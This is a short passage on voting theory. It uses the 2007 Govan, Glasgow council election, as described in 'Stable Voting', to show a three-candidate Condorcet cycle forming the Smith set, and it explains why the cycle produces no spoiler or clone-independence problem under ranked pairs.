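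A cycle in a real election need not cause either problem. *Stable Voting* describes the 2007 council election in Govan, Glasgow, where Dornan beat Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. These three formed the Smith set among eleven candidates, and ranked pairs would elect Dornan. Hunter would win if Flanagan withdrew, but Flanagan is not a spoiler because he beats Hunter. Because the Smith set has only three candidates, no pair among the eleven can violate the weak form of approximate clone independence.
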